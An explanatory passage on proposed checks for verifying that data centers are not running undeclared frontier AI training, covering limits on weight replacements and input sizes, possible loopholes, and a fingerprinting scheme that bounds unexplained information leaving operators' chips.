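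The paper argues that a data center couldn't pass the check while doing a frontier training run, even with a training algorithm designed to defeat it. The check is also meant to let developers keep their information confidential and continue running inference. That makes it less disruptive than a ban on large amounts of computing, but operators would still need a way to install new models. A service might replace its weights once a month, whereas the pretraining example replaces them 3.75 million times, so a limit on replacements could easily allow ordinary use.

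Generous limits on the size of inputs and outputs could allow useful pieces of training, while very strict ones could interfere with services that handle long documents or video. A teacher model with fixed weights could also pass the check while generating training data for a student model being trained elsewhere, because generating that text is ordinary inference.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related check that doesn't require either side to trust the other's hardware. All traffic from the operator's chips passes through a device that records cryptographic fingerprints of the encrypted data. The verifier picks outputs at random, and the operator must show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs predicts them well. The better the prediction, the less an output can carry results from undeclared work. To cover a split training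 step, the agreement would also have to specify which outputs a permitted calculation may send, because activations are as predictable as text once the weights and inputs are known.
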